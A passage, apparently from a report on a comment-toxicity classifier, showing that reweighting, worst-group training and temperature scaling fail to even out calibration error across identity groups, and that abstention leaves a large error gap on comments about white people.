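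Training methods meant to help small groups did not solve the problem. Giving rare groups more weight raised the difference in ECE to about 23 points for comments about white people and about Black people, which is far too large to be noise. Training that focuses on the group with the highest loss made ECE about equal across groups, but only by raising it from 1.0 to 11.8 points on comments that mention no identity. Temperature scaling changed nothing because the best temperature on the validation data was 1.0 for all three models.

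Abstention helped some groups more than others. When the original model answered only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell to 0.75%. The extra error on comments about men and women disappeared, but on comments about white people it was still 11.4 points. The model was confident in many of its mistakes on that group.

Surana grouped comments by the first identity each one mentions, so these figures don't measure how well the model handles comments written in a minority dialect or another language. Hu's benchmark is also English-only and has no breakdown by group or dialect. A site with such comments would need a test set for each dialect and language, labelled by annotators who know it well.
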